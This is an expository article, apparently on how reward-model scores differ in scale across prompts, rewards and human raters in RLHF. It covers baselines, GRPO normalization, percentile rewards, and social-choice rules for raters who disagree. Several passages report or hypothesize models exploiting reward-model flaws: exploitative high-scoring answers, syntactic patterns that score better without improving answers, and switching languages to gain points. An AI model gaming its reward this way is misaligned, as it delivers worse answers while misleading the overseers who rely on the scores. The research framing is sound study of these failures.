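
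Researchers took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and had six open reward models each select the top 30% of all the answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the selected answers had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then generated 12 other answers to each prompt, scored them, and subtracted their average score from the scores of that prompt's rated answers. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but when the top 30% were selected by the adjusted scores, their average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The model with the largest drop lost at least about two-thirds of its advantage over random selection.

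The subtraction failed because some prompts had better answers than others. After the subtraction, the models kept fewer answers from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers and more from the third with the worst-rated. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the offsets, but in this collection they evidently carried some information about quality. Subtracting them would probably do less harm in a collection where average quality hardly varies between prompts.

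But the raw scores were far from ideal. Keeping a better number of answers from each prompt, without changing their order within the prompt, could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points, so most of the avoidable error came from comparing scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several ways of using the generated answers to recalibrate the scores, but none clearly beat the raw scores on new prompts.

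### Choosing training prompts by score

Developers also use scores to decide which prompts to train on. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an original one million and found no improvement. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The team read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

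Their method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. Score distributions differed between domains, such as mathematics and creative writing, so the team normalized scores within each domain before selecting prompts. Otherwise a domain with generally low scores could have supplied most of the selected prompts.

On the harder of two test sets, Pre-PPO raised a large model's overall score from 34.0 to 35.1. When the model also trained on mathematics and code first, the score rose to 35.4. This combined method improved human ratings from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made a smaller model worse.

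These gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the normalization contributed. If the model really is worse at mathematics than at creative writing, normalizing within domains hides that, and the selection takes too few mathematics prompts. It also leaves any offsets between prompts in the same domain, so a creative writing prompt could still get a low score because its reference answer happened to be excellent.

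### Adding several rewards together

A developer who wants answers that are both helpful and safe may add the scores from two reward models. Offsets in either score cancel as before, but how much each quality counts now depends on the spread of its scores. If the standard deviation among answers to a prompt is 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and the two scores are uncorrelated, helpfulness accounts for 16/17 (94%) of the variance in the total, even though the developer might believe that the two rewards have equal weight.

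*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports this problem in practice. With several objectives, a common training method tended to optimize the rewards that varied most, while those that varied least had little effect. In a translation task, it exploited the readability reward at the expense of consistency with the original text. Scaling each reward to the same variance before adding them solved the problem in the settings tested.

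Rescaling scores to equal variance is only a convention. If all the answers to a harmless question are safe, their safety scores differ only by small, meaningless amounts, and rescaling makes these differences count as much as real differences in helpfulness.

### What an offset costs in noise

Reinforcement learning can't calculate the average effect of a change in the policy, so it estimates that effect from sampled answers. In the simplest policy gradient method, each sampled answer contributes its score multiplied by the direction of parameter change that would make that answer more likely. These directions average to zero over the policy's own answers, so adding a constant to every score leaves the average update unchanged, but it can make individual updates much more variable.

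Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1 and B scores 0. The policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of A over B. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to this parameter is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| | Update if the policy samples A | Update if it samples B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
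| Offset of +100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | 50.25 |
| Offset of +100, minus the average score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

To estimate the average update with a standard error one-tenth its size, we would need 100 samples with the original scores and about four million with the offset.

The standard remedy is to subtract from each score a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average score on the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged. The average score of the other answers to the same prompt is one such baseline. Including the answer itself in that average only scales the update by a constant.

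A baseline discards the level of the scores. Eight excellent answers and eight terrible ones both become eight zeros if the scores within each group are equal, and the model learns nothing from either group. This happens often when the scores are 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, it learns nothing from two-thirds of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick put the average share of such groups at 44% over about 216,000 mathematics problems. In one training run in *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with no signal rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved.

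### Borrowing a baseline from other prompts

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, restore some of the lost level by pulling each group's average toward the average over all prompts:

baseline = (1 − S) × group average + S × overall average

S = (σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of scores within a prompt and τ² is the variance of average scores between prompts. The baseline uses the same kind of shrinkage that PEBS applies to raters. If σ² is 0.2 and τ² is 0.05, then S is 0.5 for groups of G = 4 answers. With an overall success rate of 60%, a group of four failures gets a baseline of 0.3, so each answer counts as 0.3 below expectation instead of as expected.

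The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the language model Qwen3-8B. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard method, uses only the group's own scores.

| Answers per prompt | GRPO | EBPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.7% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 65.5% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| 32 | 62.9% | 62.4% |

EBPO did better than GRPO with small groups of answers and slightly worse with the largest. The 11-point gain with eight answers probably overstates the benefit. GRPO did worse with eight answers than with four, which suggests that results can vary by several points between runs. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from EBPO's baseline. A baseline can reduce noise but can't change the average direction of learning, and EBPO also rescales scores over the whole batch of prompts instead of within each group.

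EBPO depends on scores being comparable across prompts. This assumption is reasonable for right-or-wrong mathematics scores, because a 1 means a correct answer on every problem. With an ordinary reward model, a prompt with an offset of −2 would look like one the policy had failed, and the overall average would bring back some of the noise that the group average removes.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

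GRPO goes further than subtracting the group's average. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The update then uses the advantage instead of the score. This removes both the offset and the spread, so GRPO gives the same result for any positive rescaling of a prompt's scores. But it also treats groups with small score differences the same as groups with large ones.

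| Scores of two answers | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.5 and +0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | −0.005 and +0.005 | −1 and +1 |
| 10 and 11 | −0.5 and +0.5 | −1 and +1 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. With larger groups, it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt, but not how large they are compared with gaps on other prompts.

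Dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation can correct or distort them, depending on why they are close together. If the reward model uses a smaller unit on one prompt, the division restores the right scale. If the answers really are about equally good, it magnifies a trivial difference. The scores in the group look the same in both cases.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes dividing by the standard deviation because it gives more weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of attempts that are correct. That is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.22 for one it solves 5% of the time, so dividing multiplies the harder problem's weight relative to the other's by 2.3. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done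 Right"), subtracts the average but doesn't divide. It also removes a separate adjustment for the length of answers.

Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises extreme problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training run, GRPO, which keeps the division, improved on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO, which drops it, stalled. A developer who cares most about problems the model can't yet solve may therefore want to keep the division, though one who wants the highest average accuracy has a reason to drop it.

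The case against the division is stronger for learned reward models, whose scores contain noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when scores were sparse and free of noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images. The division turns these tiny differences into large advantages, and the image generator learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), dropping the division added an average of 0.06 to a measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty.

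The mathematics results of Han and colleagues fit this pattern. With four answers per prompt, GRPO and Dr. GRPO scored 58.7% and 56.7% on one model, 9.0% and 8.9% on another, and 59.9% and 60.2% on a third. Neither method had a consistent advantage when answers were scored as right or wrong.

### Replacing scores with percentiles

A more thorough correction uses only an answer's rank. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generates 100 answers to each prompt from the reference policy and replaces an answer's score with the share of those 100 that the answer beats, counting ties as half. An answer that beats 80 of them gets 0.8. Any change to a prompt's scores that preserves their order leaves these shares the same, so the method removes offsets, differences in spread and uneven steps along the scale.

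To show why this might be needed, the team took ten random prompts from a helpfulness data set and plotted the scores of 100 answers to each against their ranks. If the scores had behaved like percentiles, the points for every prompt would have fallen on the same diagonal line. For most prompts the points were far from that line, and how far varied from prompt to prompt.

The team calls this miscalibration, but the plot can't show whether the scores misrepresent quality. If 90 answers to a prompt are about equally good and ten are terrible, accurate scores should also depart from the line. The plot does show that the same score gap can correspond to very different gaps in rank on different prompts, which matters for any method that uses the size of score gaps.

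On helpfulness and harmlessness, training on percentiles gave a better trade-off between winning comparisons and staying close to the reference policy. On summarization, the trade-off was about the same. Balashankar and colleagues also adapted the percentiles to best-of-n sampling. When each model's best of four answers was compared, the adapted method's win rate was up to 3 percentage points higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8 points higher on summarization. A larger reward model judged the comparisons and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so human judges might have found different gains.

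Matrenok and colleagues use percentiles to avoid the problem of estimating Z(x). Percentiles of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z is the same for all of them:

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The ideal policy gives a top answer 10 times as often as the reference policy does, and a median answer about one-fifteenth as often. Because Z is known, the QRPO method can learn from one answer at a time by fitting log(π/π_ref) to its target value. DPO and REBEL need two answers to the same prompt to cancel Z.

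The table compares the methods on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by win rate adjusted for answer length. The starting model was Llama 8B, and the two columns show results for different training data sets. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length during training.

| Method | Magpie-Air | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% |
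| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% |

With Mistral 7B, QRPO was only 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on the first data set and tied with DPO and SimPO on the second. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO scored 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. These results show that training on percentiles works well, but they don't show that incomparable scores held the other methods back, because the methods differ in more than their treatment of scale.

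Percentiles discard more about absolute quality than the other corrections do. If every reference answer to a medical question is dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a percentile near 1, the same as the best of 100 excellent answers to another question. Percentiles also discard the sizes of gaps between scores, so an answer barely better than the median can rank far above it if many answers have similar scores. An answer better than all the reference answers gets a 1 no matter how much better it is.

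Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from absolute rewards because it doesn't need pairs, but its percentiles are still relative to each prompt's reference answers. A program that passes 30% of the tests for a hard problem can get the same percentile as one that passes all the tests for an easy problem.

Percentiles also require extra answers. With 100 reference answers, Balashankar and colleagues' bound allows an error of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. QRPO's best chat models used only one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With a single reference answer, the score shows only whether the training answer did at least as well. This worked on Magpie-Air partly because a stronger model had written the training answers, so most of them belonged near the top.

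### When the model can choose its language

In all these cases, the offset cancels only if it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The offsets between languages that Zhou and colleagues measured meet this condition if the model always answers in the language of the prompt. If the model can choose the language, the offset depends on the answer, and the model can raise its score by switching to a higher-scoring language.

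Suppose a model answers English questions in Greek once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores Greek answers one point higher than English answers of the same quality. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of Greek by exp(1/β). With β = 1, Greek answers become about 2.7 times as common, which few people would notice. With β = 0.1, they rise from 0.1% to about 96% of answers.

None of the corrections for prompts prevents this. Subtracting the group's average leaves the Greek answers one point ahead of the English ones. Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the advantage if the answers are otherwise similar, and converting scores to percentiles moves the Greek answers toward the top. Best-of-n sampling also favors the Greek answers, as does DPO if the reward model labels the pairs. The developer has to remove the offset from each answer's score before comparing answers, for example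 by subtracting each language's average score on the same content. The developer could also reject answers in a language the user didn't ask for.

Some of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers in a different language from the prompt, which may partly protect against language switching. If that penalty is larger than the score offset between languages, switching doesn't raise the score. The penalty offers less protection when the prompt mixes languages or leaves the choice of language open.

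The evidence shows that a model could raise its score by switching languages, but not whether training leads models to do so. Zhou and colleagues scored finished answers without training a model on the scores, and the experiments on prompt offsets didn't track the language of the answers. Models do learn other ways to raise their scores. Shen and colleagues found that their model learned to produce certain syntactic patterns that scored higher without improving its answers. A direct test would train a multilingual model against a reward model with a known language offset, using prompts that leave the language open, and count how often it answers in each language during training.

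## Combining the scores of people who disagree

Adding up scores from several people, like adding up several rewards, gives the most influence over the total to the scores with the widest spread. Averaging the ratings therefore assumes that a point from one person is worth the same as a point from another. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems serve people with different values, have to defend that assumption or find a rule that works without it.

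### Three people and two responses

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal rate the same two responses from 0 to 100.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 10 | +80 |
| Ben | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Cal | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Sum | 190 | 130 | +60 |

Response 1 has the higher sum, but Response 2 wins a majority vote. Response 2 also wins if each person's ratings are standardized, because the higher of a person's two ratings always becomes +1 and the lower one −1. The totals are then +1 for Response 2 and −1 for Response 1.

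Ann may be stretching the scale, using 80 points for a difference that Ben and Cal would mark with far fewer. If each of Ann's points is worth less than a quarter of one of theirs, the 80 points count for less than 20, and Response 2 is the better choice. Or Ann may have more at stake. If the question is about a drug that Ann takes, while Ben and Cal are only curious, Response 1 may be better even though most of the raters prefer Response 2. The ratings are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can show which explanation is true. Ann may also be inconsistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues found some raters to be, but asking Ann to rate the responses again could reveal that.

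### Comparing one mind with another

Economists have long disagreed about whether one person's utility, meaning how good an outcome is for that person, can be compared with another's. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but if the ratio were the same for every feeling, "we should never be able to discover the difference." In the example, this ratio is the unknown value of Ann's points.

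Lionel Robbins made such doubts influential in the 1930s. Robbins held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a value judgment, which science can't prove but a government may reasonably adopt. Many readers took him to mean that comparisons between people are meaningless, but an article on the economics site Mises Wire argues that they misread him. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins (1997) called the dispute's practical implications very slender.

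Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that we compare different people's utility all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. We estimate how someone with each friend's tastes and experience would feel. The estimate can easily be wrong, especially if the person comes from a very different culture, but it is still meaningful. Harsanyi admits that some cases may be impossible to judge, such as whether admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

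Harsanyi also distinguishes comparing differences in utility from comparing levels. Adding people's utilities requires comparable differences, so the utilities must be in the same unit, but their zero points don't have to match. John Rawls's maximin principle, which favors the option that is best for the worst-off person, requires comparable levels. For example, suppose Ben lowers both ratings by 45.

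| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 10 |
| Ben | 5 | 15 |
| Cal | 50 | 60 |
| Sum | 145 | 85 |
| Lowest rating | 5 | 10 |

Response 1 still has the higher sum, by 60 points. The lowest ratings for Responses 1 and 2 used to be 50 and 10, so Response 1 won under maximin. They are now 5 and 10, so Response 2 wins. The change in Ben's offset reversed the maximin result, even though Ben still prefers Response 2 by 10 points.

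Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". He also proved that with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that rankings may be enough for a vote, but someone judging what is best for society may need more information, such as comparable measures of welfare. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call such richer information the most promising way around Arrow's result. Raw ratings don't automatically provide it, as Sen's example of self-reported illness in Kerala and Bihar shows.

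### Adding the ratings as they are

The main reason to keep raw ratings is that strong preferences matter, and a ranking discards their strength. A theorem by Harsanyi gives this view some formal support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how alignment researchers use it. If an AI system follows the standard axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

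U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + w₃U₃(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ann's weight is less than a quarter of Ben's and Cal's, the sum favors Response 2, as it does if Ann stretches the scale by more than a factor of four. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* recounts how Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial person with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. But that person would still need to know how Ann's 80 points compare with Ben's 10.

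Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, set out what researchers assume when they rank language models by average rating. Building on a result by Craig Boutilier, they show that averaging is justified if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the value of each. Giving everyone the same 0-to-100 scale isn't enough to ensure this. In translation, a correct and an incorrect reference might serve as the endpoints, but stories can be excellent in too many different ways for this to work.

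Giving every rater's scale the same endpoints puts their scores in a common unit, but this assumes that the gap between the worst and best answers matters equally to everyone. If a terrible answer could put Ann in the hospital but would only annoy Ben, the shared endpoints hide that difference.

Averaging can also go wrong with a single rater if the form only allows whole numbers. Suppose the rater rounds up, and every story from one system is worth 2.0. Half of another system's stories are worth 1.1 and half are worth 2.1, for an average of 1.6. The first system gets an average rating of 2 and the second gets 2.5, so the system with the worse stories on average is rated higher.

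For open-ended tasks, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask people to read some output from two systems and estimate how likely they are to prefer one system's output to the other's. They tested this on stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of several sizes. Earlier work suggested five preferences among these sources, such as larger models over smaller ones. Their method recovered all five, while average ratings on a 5-point scale recovered only two. Probabilities have a clearer unit than rating points, but they measure how often someone prefers a system, not how much the preference matters to them. Two people could both answer 90% even if only one of them cares about the result.

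Adding raw scores also rewards exaggeration. If Ann's honest ratings were 60 and 50, the totals would be 160 and 170, and Response 2 would win. If she reported 90 and 10 instead, Response 1 would win. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a suitable charge for each report can make honesty the best strategy. The proof assumes that people trade off the group's decision against the charge in a simple way, which makes the charge a common unit. If people pay in money, this may favor those who can afford more.

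### Giving everyone the same spread

Standardizing scores gives each person similar influence, however they use the scale. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) strongly favors methods whose results don't change when someone shifts or stretches their scale, because there is no universal scale for utility.

Standardizing each person's scores before adding them still requires choosing a unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of combining expected-utility preferences all amount to adding utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. A raw sum uses the rating point, while a standardized sum uses each person's standard deviation, which depends on what else that person rated.

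Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have also rated many other responses, and their standard deviations are 30, 10 and 10. Ann's gap of 80 points is then about 2.7 standard deviations, while Ben's and Cal's gaps are 1 each, so Response 1 wins by 2.7 to 2. If the standard deviations were 40, 5 and 5, all three gaps would be 2 standard deviations, and Response 2 would win by 4 to 2.

Standardizing over many responses is therefore better than standardizing over two, because it preserves how strong each preference is relative to the person's others. But it still treats everyone as having the same amount at stake in the whole collection. This might be reasonable for a broad mix of everyday questions, but not if every question is about a disease that only Ann has.

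### Counting only the order

A voting rule uses only the order in which each person ranks the responses, so nobody can gain influence by using a wider range of scores. Standard preference training implicitly does something similar. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

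Halpern and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model fits as well as it can, its scores rank responses by their actual average win rates. At the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each response equals the actual one, and a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. In the example, Response 2 wins two-thirds of the time and scores about 0.69 points higher. This difference would be the same if Ann had rated the responses 51 and 50.

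The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose the developer adds two slightly worse copies of Response 1. All three people prefer the original to its copies, and Ben and Cal still prefer Response 2 to all three versions. Response 1 now wins 100% of its comparisons with each copy and 33% of those with Response 2, for an average of 78%. Response 2 wins 67% of its comparisons with each version. Response 1 therefore ranks first, although nobody's preference between Responses 1 and 2 has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but it requires someone to decide how similar two responses must be to count as close.

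Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks responses by average utility if individual differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. In general, though, no method can recover the order of average utilities from preference comparisons, even with unlimited data. Ann's vote is the same whether she rates the two responses 90 and 10 or 51 and 50, but the sum of all the raters' ratings favors Response 1 in the first case and Response 2 in the second.

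*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard training can also give less weight to people with strong preferences. In the paper's model, everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. If the features of the responses follow a normal distribution, training produces a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the first response in a pair. Someone who chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, and someone who has a 99% chance of choosing their preferred response in every pair has a weight of about 0.01.

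Their alternative finds the scores whose order agrees with as many individual choices as possible, without trying to match the exact probabilities. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. They also tested it on simulated people based on real users, without requiring symmetry. The angle between the learned and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, where 0° is a perfect match. The share of comparisons that disagreed with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

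The assumption of symmetry excludes cases like Ann's, where a minority cares much more than the majority. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the preferences are worth 1 and 10 units, the second option is better by 2.3 units on average, but people choose the first about 51% of the time. Standard training picks the first option, and so would the Sign Estimator, because it follows the majority of choices. The Sign Estimator also measures utility by consistency, but Ann could choose very consistently about something trivial.

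Halpern and colleagues also review worst-case limits on how much average utility a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. The limits depend on how consistently people choose, and the best methods lose less than standard reward learning. But the calculation first puts everyone's utility between 0 and 1, which limits how much more Ann can have at stake than Ben. Under further assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal enough to optimize other goals, such as favoring responses with broad appeal, but it can't show how much Ann's stake should count.

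Reward models can fail where voting rules succeed. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses earlier proofs that a reward model using a weighted sum of fixed features of a response can score b above a even if everyone prefers a. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so fitting the others better may mean getting the unanimous one wrong.

### Protecting the worst-off group

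When scores are averaged, small gains for a majority can outweigh a large loss for a minority. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one reward model falls short of what a group wants. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. In one experiment with simulated raters, when two groups were equally large, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model's accuracy was 72% for the first and 42% for the second.

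The method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains one policy, at each step improving the reward of the group whose average is currently lowest. The table shows how often the policy's answers beat the starting model's, judged by the preferences of the second group in each data set.

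| Data set | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin apparently learned from equally large groups, so the middle column is the fairest comparison. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 played the raters and judged the results on only 50 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short, but Ann and Ben can't both have their preferred response.

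MaxMin also requires identifying the worst-off group, so the groups' score levels must be comparable. But the zero point of each group's reward model is arbitrary. Adding five points to all of one group's scores would make that group look better off, and training might then prioritize it less. This is the same problem as lowering Ben's ratings by 45. A developer could instead measure each group's improvement over the starting model, which removes the offset but still requires a common unit. *MPO* (2025) reports that the method also takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing rewards can make training unstable.

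Park and colleagues study a family of rules that ranges from the average to the minimum. For N people with rewards r₁ to r_N, the combined reward is

(1/α) × log(average of exp(α × rᵢ))

At α = 0 the rule is the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, low rewards count for more, and in the limit only the lowest one matters. The table applies the rule to the ratings after Ben lowers them.

| α | Response 1 | Response 2 |
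|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| −0.05 | 24.7 | 19.6 |
| −0.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 5 | 10 |

The choice changes between −0.05 and −0.1. With Ben's original ratings, Response 1 wins at all of these values. Park and colleagues support the family with six axioms from social choice theory, such as treating everyone alike and never counting a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as a change for the worse. Positive values of α violate the transfer condition because they favor the highest rewards. Under another axiom, adding the same constant to everyone's rewards shouldn't change the choice, but this doesn't cover a constant added only to Ben's.

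The axioms don't determine α either, and the right value depends on the scale. An α of −0.1 on a 100-point scale has the same effect as −10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues mention a competing family of rules that isn't affected by rescaling the scores but is affected by adding a constant to them.

### What shared anchors can settle

If Ann, Ben and Cal also rate two fixed responses, a developer can check whether Ann is stretching the scale. The developer can rescale each person's scores so that the worse fixed response gets 0 and the better one gets 1. The results can be very different depending on how each person rated those two responses.

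| Ratings of the two anchors | Sum for Response 1 | Sum for Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 10 and 90, Ben and Cal 50 and 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone 10 and 90 | 2 | 1.25 |

In the first row, Ann uses eight times as many points as Ben and Cal for the same difference, so the correction shrinks Ann's gap and Response 2 wins. In the second row, all three use the scale the same way, so Ann's larger gap reflects a much larger perceived difference between the responses, and Response 1 wins. The correction works if everyone sees the same quality in the anchors and judges them by the standard they use for other responses.

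Even in a common unit, corrected ratings measure perceived quality, not how much each rater has at stake. Ann and Ben might see the same difference in accuracy between two answers about a drug that only Ann takes. Their corrected ratings would be identical and would not show that Ann has more to lose. A separate slope for each rater, as in PEBS, has the same limitation.

Harsanyi explains that asking people to choose between gambles can show whether one difference matters more to Ann than another does, but not whether it matters more to Ann than to Ben. To compare Ann with Ben, a developer needs information from outside the ratings, such as who takes the drug, and a judgment about how much that information should count.

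### When a correction hides real harm

A correction can also remove the information a developer needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. But this information matters a great deal to the low-income students. The table adds invented ratings to this example, with 80% of users in the high-income group.

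| | Without grant information | With grant information |
|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 70 | 68 |
| Low-income students | 20 | 60 |
| Average of all students | 60 | 66.4 |
| Average after standardizing each group | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The raw average is higher when the chatbot includes the information. Standardizing gives a 2-point inconvenience the same weight as a 40-point benefit, so the majority wins and the chatbot leaves the information out. A majority vote gives the same result.

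Subtracting each group's average without changing the spread would still lead to the right choice here, because it would preserve the low-income group's 40-point gap. But it would hide which group the chatbot serves worst, because the low-income students' average rating of 40 and the other students' average of 69 would both become 0.

These ratings are hypothetical, and researchers don't seem to have measured how often such over-correction happens in real preference data. Using raw ratings can also be a mistake, because they would give more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving those people could be dangerous.

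A sensible precaution is to compare the decision before and after the correction. If the decision changes, the developer can look for evidence that doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale, such as how many students missed out on a grant. This is close to Sen's proposal to consider what people are able to do. Harsanyi notes that Rawls, too, later identified the worst-off by their resources instead of their utility. Both approaches still require someone to decide which abilities or resources matter most.

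A developer can also train a reward model to show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, a drop that revealed the conflict between the two criteria.

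They then judged responses by the low end of the predicted range, which penalizes answers that score very badly by one of the standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, another version of the model preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. It was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66% versus 68%. The same approach might flag responses that seriously harm a minority, but the experiment tested a conflict between two labeling tasks, not between groups of people.

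### Personal models and shared decisions

With a separate model for each person, Ann can get Response 1 while Ben and Cal get Response 2, and no one needs to compare their utilities. The low-income student can get information about grants even if most users don't want it. Separate models work well for choices that affect only the user, such as the length or tone of an answer.

Most people give too little feedback to train a personal reward model. Park and colleagues therefore learn a set of features from everyone's choices and give each person their own weights on those features. They also study a version that sorts people into groups and trains a model for each group. More groups can match people's preferences more closely, but leave less data for each model. Each group's model still has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and a student placed in the wrong group could lose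 the grant information again. Halpern and colleagues add that personal models may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

Personal models also don't help with decisions that affect several people. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that learning a reward model for each group doesn't determine what a single policy should do. If Ann wants detailed instructions for something that could endanger Ben, Ben has a stake in the answer she gets. A company may need one rule for which requests its model refuses, and an AI agent working for a team can often make only one decision.

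Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to preserve disagreement, such as showing users more than one answer, writing a consensus statement, or choosing at random between policies. If the system picked one of the three people at random and followed their preference, it would give Response 1 a third of the time. That gives everyone an equal chance of deciding without comparing their utilities, but it again ignores whether Ann has more at stake. It would also be a strange way to decide whether to help with a dangerous request, since someone who was refused could ask again.
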